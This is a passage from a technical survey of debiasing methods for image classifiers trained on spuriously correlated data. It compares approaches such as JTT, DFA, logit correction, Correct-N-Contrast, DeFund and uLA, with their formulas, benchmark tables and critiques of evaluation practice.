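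Liu and colleagues then used the true group labels to examine the error sets. They report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. Multiplying these factors by the group sizes gives the approximate make-up of each error set:

| Dataset | Group | Type | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | aligned | 73% | 1% |
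| | Waterbird on water | aligned | 22% | 53% |
| | Landbird on water | conflicting | 4% | 27% |
| | Waterbird on land | conflicting | 1% | 19% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | aligned | 41% | 13% |
| | Blond woman | aligned | 14% | 76% |
| | Non-blond woman | conflicting | 44% | under 1% |
| | Blond man | conflicting | 1% | 9% |

The error sets contain most of the rarest group in each dataset, with 87.5% of the waterbirds on land and 94.7% of the blond men. But most images in these sets are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds and blond people are uncommon in the training data. JTT therefore corrects class imbalance as well as the spurious correlation, and correcting the imbalance contributes to its scores. Removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

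Replacing each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group made little difference, giving an accuracy of 86.0%. Keeping the set fixed for long stretches of training did matter. Recomputing it every 10 passes from the second network's own errors lowered accuracy to 77.1%, while recomputing it every 50 passes gave 88.6%.

JTT needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to choose its settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. With only 119 group-labelled validation images, JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, and with half as many it reached 76.0%. Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did, may avoid the need for group labels.

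### Swapping features to create new exceptions

Repeating the same few images has limits, because a network can memorise them. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested how much variety matters by changing the number of distinct bias-conflicting images in the dataset separately from their share of each training batch. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

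| Conflicting images in the dataset | Conflicting images in each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Training on five times as many different exceptions, shown rarely, worked better than repeating a small number until they filled half of every batch. The experiment needed group labels to control the batches, but it suggests a limit to how well any method can work if it only reweights or repeats images.

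The bias-aligned images contain digits written in every style, and *Disentangled feature augmentation* (DFA) tries to use this variety. One encoder produces a vector $z_i$ for the target attribute and another produces $z_b$ for the bias attribute. Each encoder has its own classifier, which takes both vectors joined together as input. The bias encoder and its classifier are trained with generalised cross-entropy, and the target encoder and its classifier are trained with LfF's sample weights. Gradients from each classifier's loss do not reach the other classifier's encoder.

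After 10,000 steps, the method also shuffles the bias vectors within each batch, which creates bias-conflicting examples from pairs of bias-aligned images without generating new images. If most 0s are red and most 1s are green, joining $z_i$ from a red 0 with $z_b$ from a green 1 gives roughly the representation of a green 0. The target classifier is then trained to predict 0, and the bias classifier is trained to predict 1, the green image's label.

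On Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, the two encoders and the weights raised accuracy from 52.1% to 74.0%, and delayed swapping raised it further to 81.7%. Swapping from the start gave only 72.3%, presumably because the vectors did not yet separate digit from colour. The separation was still incomplete after training, since the target classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.4% when Lee and colleagues gave it a bias vector from another image.

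With 99.5% of training images bias-aligned, DFA reached 65.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, against 52.5% for LfF. The gains were much smaller on more complicated images, including Corrupted CIFAR-10. On BFFHQ, a set of portraits in which most women are young and most men are old, DFA predicted age with 63.9% accuracy on the bias-conflicting portraits, against 62.2% for LfF.

### A cleaner biased model

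Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, examined the first, biased network. Generalised cross-entropy reduces but does not eliminate the influence of bias-conflicting images on this network, so it still learns something about the target attribute. To measure the effect, they used group labels to remove images from the biased network's training data, while training the debiased network on all the images. The biased network used ordinary cross-entropy in this experiment. The table gives the debiased network's unbiased accuracy when 99% of the training images are bias-aligned. In *Dogs & Cats*, the bias attribute is the animal's colour.

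| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four-fifths of the conflicting images, which made up less than 1% of the data, raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Also discarding aligned images undid much of the gain, because the biased network needs enough of them to learn the shortcut.

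*BiasEnsemble* does the filtering without group labels. It trains five networks from different random starting points for 1,000 steps each, using generalised cross-entropy. An image counts as aligned for a network if the network gives the right label a probability of at least 0.99. The biased network then trains only on images that count as aligned for at least three of the five. Using five networks works better than using one because they pick up different parts of the same shortcut. When the shortcut was gender, for example, one network focused mainly on the lips and another on the hair.

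The quality of the filter varied by dataset. On Colored MNIST, it kept almost all the bias-aligned images and only 1.4% of the bias-conflicting ones, but it kept 24% of the conflicting images on BFFHQ and 51% on BAR. The table shows unbiased accuracy at 99% alignment. This version of BAR includes some conflicting training images.

| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | BAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
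| Standard training | 51.1% | 61.0% | 48.1% | 70.6% |
| LfF | 76.8% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 81.2% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 73.4% |
| DFA | 80.0% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 70.3% |
| DFA with BiasEnsemble | 82.1% | 73.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |

BiasEnsemble improved both LfF and DFA on all four datasets. The reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues give the best test accuracy that each network reached during training. The earlier methods also look weaker in this comparison than in their own papers. LfF had no advantage over standard training on BAR, and DFA did worse than LfF on BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats. On BFFHQ with 5% conflicting images, LfF scored 79.8%, below standard training's 82.9%, but adding BiasEnsemble raised LfF's score to 85.5%.

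Someone who knows what the shortcut looks like can also bias the first network through its architecture. ReBias, an earlier method, uses a biased network that processes only small patches, so it can learn colour and texture but not overall shape. At 99.5% alignment, ReBias scored 70.5% on Colored MNIST in the DFA comparison, above DFA's 65.2%, but it had the advantage of using a convolutional network while the other methods used a simpler one. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it scored 22.3%, no better than standard training.

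### Correcting the scores instead of the weights

*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* keeps LfF's biased network but does not use it to reweight images. It estimates how common each group is and adds the logarithm of that frequency to the debiased network's scores, or logits, during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(f_y(x)+\ln\hat P_{y,a}\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(f_{y'}(x)+\ln\hat P_{y',a}\big)}.$$

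Here $f_y(x)$ is the score for label $y$, $a$ is the bias attribute of the image, and $\hat P_{y,a}$ is the estimated share of training images with that label and attribute.

If 475 of a dataset's 1,000 images show boats on water and 25 show cars on water, the shares are 0.475 and 0.025. When the network gives "boat" and "car" the same score for an image on water, the correction turns the probabilities into 95% and 5%. The loss is then 0.05 if the image shows a boat and 3.00 if it shows a car. Learning that water means boat barely reduces the loss, since the correction already accounts for this. To reduce the loss further, the network has to learn from the vehicle. Without the correction at test time, the network classifies the image as though boats and cars were equally common on water.

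The paper proves that minimising this loss maximises unbiased accuracy, provided each image has a single, identifiable value of the bias attribute. In practice, both the attribute and the group shares are estimates. An image that the biased network classifies as a boat is treated as an image on water, regardless of what it shows. This is simplest when each class has exactly one matching value of the bias attribute. The paper gives extensions for other cases, some of which require knowing which classes share a value.

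The method also uses *Group MixUp* to make the exceptions more varied. Group MixUp blends an image that the biased network gets wrong with one of the same class that it gets right, and gives the misclassified image at least half the weight. On the bias-conflicting portraits in BFFHQ, standard training scored 56.9%, Group MixUp alone 63.2%, the corrected loss alone 66.5% and both together 69.7%.

Correcting the scores worked better than LfF's reweighting, which scored 62.2% with the same kind of biased network. Nam and colleagues may have preferred reweighting to changing predictions because of the particular rule they tested. The table compares the main variants by bias-conflicting accuracy on BFFHQ, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99.5% alignment, and worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets.

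| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 35.2% | 56.7% | 62.9% | 46.9% |
| LfF | 52.5% | 62.2% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 53.0% | 65.3% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| DFA | 65.2% | 63.9% | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| Logit correction | 71.3% | 70.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| GroupDRO (uses group labels) | 63.1% | – | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Logit correction nearly matched GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Smaller differences are less reliable, because many baseline figures come from other papers and results for the same method vary. For example, Nam and colleagues reported 63.4% for LfF on their own version of Colored MNIST at this alignment, 11 points above the figure in the table.

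### Choosing pairs for contrastive learning

Contrastive learning can use the biased network's predictions to decide which images to compare. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, start with a network trained in the standard way, with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. They then train a second network with a *supervised contrastive loss*, in which images of the same class count as matches. Their method, CNC, chooses the images as follows:

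1. Pick an anchor, say a waterbird on land that the first network calls a landbird.
2. As matches, pick images of the same class with a different prediction. Here these are waterbirds that the first network classifies correctly, mostly on water.
3. As negatives, pick images of another class with the same prediction. Here these are landbirds that it calls landbirds, mostly on land.
4. Update the second network with a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and the usual classification loss.

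The anchor shares a background with the negatives but not with its matches, so the background cannot help the model bring the anchor closer to its matches or tell it apart from the negatives. Choosing pairs this way deliberately uses the suppression that Robinson and colleagues proved for hard negatives.

Choosing pairs by class alone did not help. On Waterbirds, ordinary supervised contrastive learning reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.3%, almost the same as the 62.6% from standard training. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues relaxed only the choice of negatives.

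| How CNC chooses negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different class, any prediction | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Different class and same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |

In the same study, JTT scored 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, so CNC beat it by about five and seven points. On CivilComments, CNC scored 68.9%, slightly below the 69.3% reported for JTT. CNC and logit correction have such close scores on CelebA, and the worst group there is so small, that we can't tell which method is better.

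The study also included a five-class Colored MNIST with 99.5% alignment, on which worst-group accuracy was 77.4% for CNC and 74.5% for JTT. LfF scored 0% on the worst group, the same as standard training, and its average accuracy was 25.0%.

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a bound on the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss within a class $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wg}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{avg}}\le BC_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{align}}+\max_g\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

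The alignment loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{align}}$ is the largest average distance between the representations of two groups in the class. $B$ limits the weights of the final layer, $C_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. $|\mathcal{G}_y|$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in a group. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$.

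The bound explains why bringing the groups together should help, but it is loose for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the last term alone, at 95% confidence, is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The experiments are better evidence, since CNC brought the groups closer together and its representations contained much less information about the background than those of standard training or JTT.

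Errors in the first network's predictions also hurt CNC somewhat less than JTT. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues replaced those predictions with the true colours, then randomised some of them. With none randomised, CNC scored 80.6% and JTT 78.4%. With 10% randomised, CNC scored 61.3% and JTT 53.8%. Both methods therefore depend heavily on how closely the first network's predictions match the bias attribute.

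### Newer alternatives

The methods above date from 2020 to 2022, and some later work tries to do without a biased model's errors. In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) object that error-based methods usually need group labels for tuning and address only one bias attribute per class, though a class may have several. They found that, in a network trained to recognise hair colour, gender was easier to decode from the early layers than from the later ones. Their method therefore clusters each class's images by their early-layer features, so that the images in a cluster share some attribute other than the target. An added loss then makes each cluster's feature distribution in a later layer resemble that of the whole class.

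Debiasify needs neither a second network nor weights on individual images. Bayasi and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 2.5 points higher than GroupDRO's. On photographs of skin lesions, with skin tone as the bias attribute, its worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, about three points above the next-best method. The number of clusters still depends on a threshold whose best value differed between datasets and even between target attributes on CelebA.

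*EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, adapts LfF's two-network approach to recordings that can have several emotion labels at once. A prediction can then be right for some labels and wrong for others, so one of the adapted methods uses accuracy over all the labels to judge whether an example is easy for a network.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside a network trained in the standard way. Like LfF, it reweights the loss, but it bases the weights on how common aligned and conflicting examples are. With 99% alignment and equal constants, a conflicting example would count 99 times as much as an aligned one, compared with about 26 times in the worked example for LfF. Such weights require an estimate of which examples conflict, and LfF gets this estimate from its biased network.

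*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses gradients to identify the bias in a frozen classifier and corrects for it at test time, without retraining or group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Both results are far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%, although the Waterbirds comparison is uneven because the 2026 study used a smaller network. The correction is therefore most useful when retraining is impossible, or as a quick check before deciding whether to retrain.

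## Biased models built from self-supervised encoders

A biased model can identify bias-conflicting images only if it keeps misclassifying them, but a network trained with labels often memorizes them instead. In their 2022 work on effective rank, Park and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on data that was 95% bias-aligned. The classifiers misclassified 19.8% of the conflicting training images in Colored MNIST but only 0.06% in Corrupted CIFAR-10, or one or two of roughly 2,500 images. JTT limits memorization by stopping training early, and Learning from Failure does so by changing the loss. Another option is to train an encoder without labels, freeze it and train a linear probe on top.

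A self-supervised encoder trains without labels, so it can't memorise them, and a linear probe trained on its outputs can memorise few. With the 512 outputs of a ResNet-18, a two-class probe can fit arbitrary labels on at most 513 images. On a training set of 10,000 faces, it will get most of the exceptions to the spurious correlation right only if the representation contains a feature that distinguishes them.

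However, if the encoder records the target attribute clearly, a probe may classify many exceptions correctly without memorising any. Park and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on digits with random colours, then trained a probe on digits with 99.5% alignment. The probe correctly classified 70.0% of the bias-conflicting test digits, compared with 96.1% for a probe trained on balanced data. Using such a probe's errors to find the exceptions would miss most of them. Park and colleagues' method, DeFund, therefore deliberately damages the encoder. A later method, uLA, leaves the encoder intact and relies on the probe to use mainly the shortcut.

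### DeFund and the rank loss

DeFund (debiasing framework with unlabeled data) makes the features of one encoder redundant, so that it has room for little besides the easiest ones. For a batch of images, let the vector $u_i$ hold the values of feature $i$, with their mean subtracted. The correlation between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{i,j}=\frac{u_i^\top u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

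and the *rank loss* is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{i,j}^2 .$$

With three features, the loss is −0.24 if every pair has a correlation of 0.2 and −4.86 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Minimising it makes the features copies of one another, which drives the effective rank towards zero. This is the opposite of what Barlow Twins does. The rank loss uses no labels, so it can simply be added to a self-supervised loss. The full method has four steps:

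1. Train the main encoder with SimCLR on all the images.
2. Train a second encoder in the same way, but add the rank loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}$.
3. Freeze the second encoder, train a linear probe on it with the target labels, and collect the training images it gets wrong. This is the error set $E$.
4. Freeze the main encoder and train a new probe on it, counting each image in $E$ several times:

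$$\ell_{\mathrm{debias}}=\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ was between 5 and 15. If only some images have labels, step 4 fine-tunes the main encoder as well.

Several experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that redundancy favours the shortcut, though they have no proof. When they trained SimCLR on images like those in STL-digits with increasing amounts of rank loss, a probe's accuracy on the digits rose relative to its accuracy on the objects. Adding the rank loss to the supervised classifiers raised *recall*, the share of all conflicting images that the error set included, from 19.8% to 95.9% on Colored MNIST and from 0.06% to 51.4% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Precision, the share of the error set that was conflicting, rose as well. With only 60% alignment, recall on Colored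 MNIST still rose from 0.9% to 61.0%.

### Results on faces

The main tests use CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of portraits. In "UTKFace, age", the target is gender and the bias attribute is age, because nearly all the males in the training set are adults and most of the females are children. In "UTKFace, gender", the target is whether the annotators recorded the person as white, and the bias attribute is gender. The CelebA task is to recognise heavy make-up, with gender as the bias attribute. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on bias-conflicting images, and the last three give unbiased accuracy.

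| Method | Age, conflicting | Gender, conflicting | Make-up, conflicting | Age, unbiased | Gender, unbiased | Make-up, unbiased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard supervised training | 45.4% | 65.7% | 54.2% | 71.0% | 79.5% | 74.1% |
| JTT | 63.8% | 71.2% | 62.4% | 69.4% | 77.6% | 74.7% |
| SimCLR | 36.4% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 66.3% | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| SimCLR with rank loss | 26.6% | 50.9% | 43.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 68.3% |
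| SimCLR, own errors upweighted | 53.0% | 58.3% | 50.1% | 64.6% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| DeFund | 59.5% | 63.7% | 58.4% | 70.6% | 74.9% | 73.1% |

The row for the rank loss shows that it produces a more biased encoder. On the first task, accuracy on conflicting faces fell by almost ten points. Unbiased accuracy is the average of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting faces, so accuracy on aligned faces must have stayed at about 96%.

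DeFund improved on SimCLR by 23.1, 7.4 and 11.5 points on the conflicting images in three tasks. Part of this gain doesn't require a biased model. A probe on the ordinary encoder already makes errors on conflicting images, and upweighting those errors accounts for 16.6 of the 23.1 points on the first task. It accounts for less than a third of the gain on the other two, where most of the improvement came from the biased encoder. JTT still scored higher than DeFund on conflicting images in all three tasks, though it trains a whole network with labels.

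The error sets help to explain the differences between tasks:

| Task | SimCLR precision | SimCLR recall | Biased encoder precision | Biased encoder recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UTKFace, age | 68.3% | 44.6% | 68.7% | 75.9% |
| UTKFace, gender | 33.4% | 39.6% | 30.0% | 50.9% |
| CelebA, make-up | 52.3% | 28.2% | 55.3% | 32.5% |

The first training set has 956 conflicting faces, which are boys and adult women. The biased encoder found about 730 of them, and the ordinary one about 430. The biased encoder also flagged about 330 men and girls by mistake, which seems to have hurt DeFund's accuracy. When Park and colleagues instead gave extra weight to the true conflicting faces, accuracy on conflicting test faces was 62.0%, little better than DeFund's 59.5%, but unbiased accuracy was 78.9%, against 70.6%. DeFund lowered accuracy on aligned faces by about 14 points, while upweighting the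 true conflicting faces barely lowered it.

Park and colleagues chose DeFund's settings in a way that inflates these results. Among models that beat SimCLR on unbiased test accuracy, they reported the one with the highest accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. They tried several values of $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ on each task, while SimCLR has neither setting. Choosing a model this way also requires group labels, which someone who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have. *BiasEdit* (2026) describes a related problem with *SelecMix* (2022), another method based on a biased model. SelecMix had the best peak accuracy on conflicting images in three datasets, including Waterbirds, but lost a good deal of accuracy on aligned ones.

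Nor were the encoders purely self-supervised, since both started from a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet's labels.

On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 17.1% for a probe on SimCLR and 77.9% for DeFund, still below the 81.1% published for JTT with a larger network. DeFund did relatively better when labels were scarce. With 10% of the CelebA labels, its worst-group accuracy was 80.8% and JTT's was 79.2%, a difference of about three images of blond men. The gap was larger on heavy make-up, where DeFund reached 60.5% on conflicting images and JTT reached 51.5%. Park and colleagues attribute this to JTT's network memorising the few conflicting images in its training data. DeFund also learned from the other 90% of the images without their labels, which may matter as much.

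### Other ways to bias an encoder

An encoder can also be biased without the rank loss. Raising SimCLR's temperature lowered effective rank and accuracy on conflicting images in both UTKFace and CelebA. A strong penalty on large weights had the same effect on UTKFace but not on CelebA, and stopping pretraining early made little difference. On CelebA make-up, a small convolutional network was a poor substitute for the ResNet-18. It misclassified too many ordinary images, so the precision of its error set was only 27.5%, half that of the ResNet-18.

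Reversing these changes did not remove the bias, so it seems much easier to usefully increase an encoder's bias than to reduce it. Park and colleagues trained SimCLR's features to be uncorrelated and report that the representations remained biased. Implicit feature modification raised accuracy on conflicting UTKFace images only from 36.4% to 37.5% at its best setting, and lowered it to 33.7% at its strongest.

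### uLA and logit adjustment

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use one self-supervised encoder for both the biased and the debiased model. Their method, *unsupervised logit adjustment* (uLA), builds on the logit correction described in the previous section but prepares the biased model in advance instead of training the two networks together:

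1. Train an encoder with MoCo on the training images, without labels.
2. Freeze it and train a linear probe to predict the target. The probe's prediction $\hat y_b$ stands in for the unknown bias attribute.
3. Estimate how often each true label goes with each prediction of the probe.
4. Start a second network from the same encoder, with a new final layer, and fine-tune all of it with scores shifted according to step 3.
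5. Drop the shift when classifying new images.

Step 3 uses a *soft confusion matrix*. An ordinary confusion matrix counts how many cows the probe called cows and how many it called camels. The soft version adds up the probe's probabilities, so a cow to which the probe gives 90% "cow" and 10% "camel" adds 0.9 to one cell and 0.1 to the other:

$$\hat P(y,y_b)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_b(y_b\mid x_n)\,\mathbb{1}[y_n=y].$$

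A temperature adjusts these probabilities in case the probe is too sure or too unsure of itself. Dividing by the total for each prediction gives $\hat P(y\mid y_b)$, and the second network trains on

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\!\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\ln\hat P(y\mid\hat y_b(x))\big),$$

where $h_\theta(x)_y$ is its score for label $y$ and $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift. With $\eta=1$, this has the same form as logit correction. Using the conditional share instead of the joint one changes every label's score by the same amount, which makes no difference to the probabilities.

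Suppose that 95% of the images the biased model calls "cow" are cows and 5% are camels, perhaps because it relies on the grass. For all these images, training shifts the cow score by ln 0.95 = −0.05 and the camel score by ln 0.05 = −3.0. If one of them shows a camel on grass, the network has to score "camel" 2.94 higher than "cow" to give the two labels equal probability. As in logit correction, that lead has to come from the animal. Without the shift at test time, the same lead gives "camel" a probability of 95%. With $\eta=1.5$, the network would need a lead of 4.42, which gives "camel" a probability of 99% at test time.

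### What the theory guarantees

Proposition 2.1 in the paper applies to logit adjustment that uses the true bias attribute $z$ instead of the probe's prediction. It assumes that all combinations of target and bias values are equally common in the test data, that images within each combination follow the same distribution as in training, and that the model family in the formula above contains the true distribution $p(y\mid x,z)$. Under these assumptions, the network that minimises the loss maximises a lower bound on unbiased accuracy.

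The proof considers a classifier that predicts the label and the bias attribute together. Under these assumptions, its score is the product of a factor that depends on the label and one that depends on the bias attribute, so the highest-scoring label is the same for every value of the attribute. The lower bound follows because predicting both correctly is never more likely than predicting the label correctly.

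The assumption about the model family is strong. It requires the image to provide the same evidence for "camel" over "cow" whatever the background, which would fail if sand hid a camel's outline but grass did not. The result is a lower bound, so it does not rule out another network having higher accuracy. It also doesn't cover errors in the biased model that uLA depends on.

Those errors did little harm on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where Tsirigotis and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between uLA and a version that used the true bias attribute. The theory corresponds to $\eta=1$, but the hyperparameter search gave 1.5 on CelebA and 3.0 on Waterbirds, the largest value in the search.

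### A validation score without group labels

JTT and learning from failure both did badly when researchers chose their settings by average accuracy. Because uLA's biased model is finished before the second network starts training, it can also help to choose the settings. Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation images into cells by true label and biased prediction, measure accuracy in each cell, and take the average:

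$$\widehat{\mathrm{BalAcc}}=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,y_b}\mathrm{Acc}_{y,y_b},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. As with unbiased accuracy, a network that merely copies the biased model scores only 50% when there are two classes. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the team used the accuracy of the worst cell instead. The same score decides when to stop training.

The score's usefulness depends on the biased model. If that model has memorised everything and also classifies the validation images correctly, the cells for its mistakes are nearly empty and the score adds little to ordinary accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this by training networks with many different settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% alignment. The correlation between validation score and unbiased test accuracy was 0.819 (95% confidence interval 0.721 to 0.885) when the biased model was a probe on a self-supervised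 encoder, and 0.690 (0.588 to 0.770) when it was a network trained end to end with labels. The intervals overlap slightly, and even the higher correlation leaves about a third of the variation in test accuracy unexplained.

Training length still mattered when the encoder was frozen. On CelebA, the search selected ten passes over the data for both the encoder and the probe, and on Waterbirds it selected 50 steps for the probe, in each case the shortest option available. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it selected the longest. uLA's advantage is that it can make this choice without group labels.

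### Results on Corrupted CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and CelebA

Contrastive augmentations can accidentally erase a bias, so Tsirigotis and colleagues left random colour changes out of pretraining on Colored MNIST. They also checked whether the MoCo encoder captured the bias in Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% alignment. A probe on the encoder identified the type of corruption in 82% of unbiased test images, but a probe trained to identify the object was right in only 37%. A model that relied only on the corruption would have identified the object in 10%, so the biased model also made some use of the objects.

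The table gives unbiased accuracy in the same setting, with three ways of pretraining the encoder.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Standard supervised training | 25.8% |
| GroupDRO (uses group labels) | 38.3% |
| uLA with Barlow Twins | 50.1% |
| uLA with BYOL | 59.7% |
| uLA with MoCo | 62.5% |

The best score is 25 points above logit correction's 37.3% and was reached with the same biased images and no outside data. Pretraining and logit adjustment both seem necessary, because fine-tuning the MoCo encoder in the ordinary way was not much better than training from scratch. When 99.5% of the images matched the bias, however, there were too few exceptions for better pretraining to help, and uLA scored 34.4% to logit correction's 34.6%.

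MoCo and BYOL performed similarly, given BYOL's standard deviation of two points. Tsirigotis and colleagues suspect that Barlow Twins did worse because it fits its features to correlations in the training data that change at test time. The comparison can't confirm this, because replacing the encoder changes both the biased model and the starting point of the debiased model.

The measure on the other two datasets is worst-group accuracy. MaskTune hides parts of the input in a second round of training.

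| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | none | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | none | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | none | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Logit correction | validation | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The second row shows an earlier method from *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations* (Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, 2021), which also avoids group labels in training and validation. On CelebA, uLA beat this method by almost eight points and came within two points of logit correction, though uLA's results had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs.

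On Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, with no MoCo training, to match earlier work. The 86.1% is therefore not evidence for self-supervised pretraining, but it shows that a probe on a frozen encoder can serve as the biased model even when the encoder was pretrained with labels.

### A committee of small classifiers

A single biased model can be unreliable. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, trained biased classifiers on CelebA that differed only in their random starting weights. The share of conflicting images among their errors varied by up to four percentage points, and the classifiers disagreed about which conflicting images were hard.

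Their method trains 30 or 40 small classifiers on a frozen BYOL encoder, each on its own random subset of the labelled data. On CelebA a subset has 300 images, so it should contain only two or three blond men. A classifier cannot memorise exceptions outside its subset, and the few inside it give little reason to abandon the shortcut. The weight of an image in training the main classifier is

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{c(x)+0.02},$$

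where $c(x)$ is the share of the committee that classifies it correctly. An image that everyone gets right has a weight of 0.98, one that half of them get right 1.9, and one that nobody gets right 50. As training goes on, the committee also learns from the main classifier's predictions. Exceptions that the main classifier has mastered then lose weight, and the harder ones keep theirs.

Kim and colleagues also test the encoder with an ordinary classifier on top, which separates the effect of pretraining from that of the committee. The table gives results for CelebA hair colour.

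| Method | Conflicting images | Unbiased | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard supervised training | 52.5% | 70.3% | 47.2% |
| BYOL, ordinary classifier | 66.8% | 80.5% | 38.5% |
| BYOL, committee | 87.2% | 88.9% | 85.5% |

The BYOL encoder alone scores better than supervised training on the first two measures and worse on the third. The supervised worst-group figure comes from another paper, which used a larger network, so the BYOL encoder may not really be worse on that measure. The committee added 20 points on conflicting images and 47 on the worst group. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, the encoder made more difference than the committee. Accuracy rose from 24.9% with supervised training to 34.2% with BYOL and an ordinary classifier, and to 36.0% with the committee.

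### Large pretrained encoders

These methods date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly train a ResNet on the biased dataset itself. More recent work often starts from a large pretrained encoder. Such an encoder usually represents the target attribute well, which helps the debiased model. It is a poor basis for the biased model, however, because a probe trained on its features may classify too many of the exceptions correctly.

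*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds a biased model from CLIP by removing information about the target class from the image features. It encodes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", projects the directions of these prompts out of the features, and trains the biased probe on what remains. The biased-prompts method instead removes directions that describe the bias attribute, to make CLIP fairer.

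A linear regression shows why the projection should work. Suppose the label equals a bird feature, which is 1 or −1, and a background feature has the same value in 95% of images. The best weights are 1 for the bird and 0 for the background, but if the projection removes the bird feature, the best weight for the background rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The paper's Proposition 1 shows more generally that the weight on the spurious feature rises whenever, after controlling for the remaining features, that feature correlates positively with what the projection removed.

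The rest of the method is a form of logit adjustment. It splits each class into two pseudo-groups, the examples the biased probe classified correctly and those it misclassified. A new linear classifier learns to predict the pseudo-group, with a correction for how common each one is. The method then adds the classifier's weights for the two pseudo-groups in each class. Zhu and colleagues present the result as optimal for unbiased accuracy, but this is only approximately true, because the optimal rule would add the groups' corrected probabilities, whereas adding weights multiplies them.

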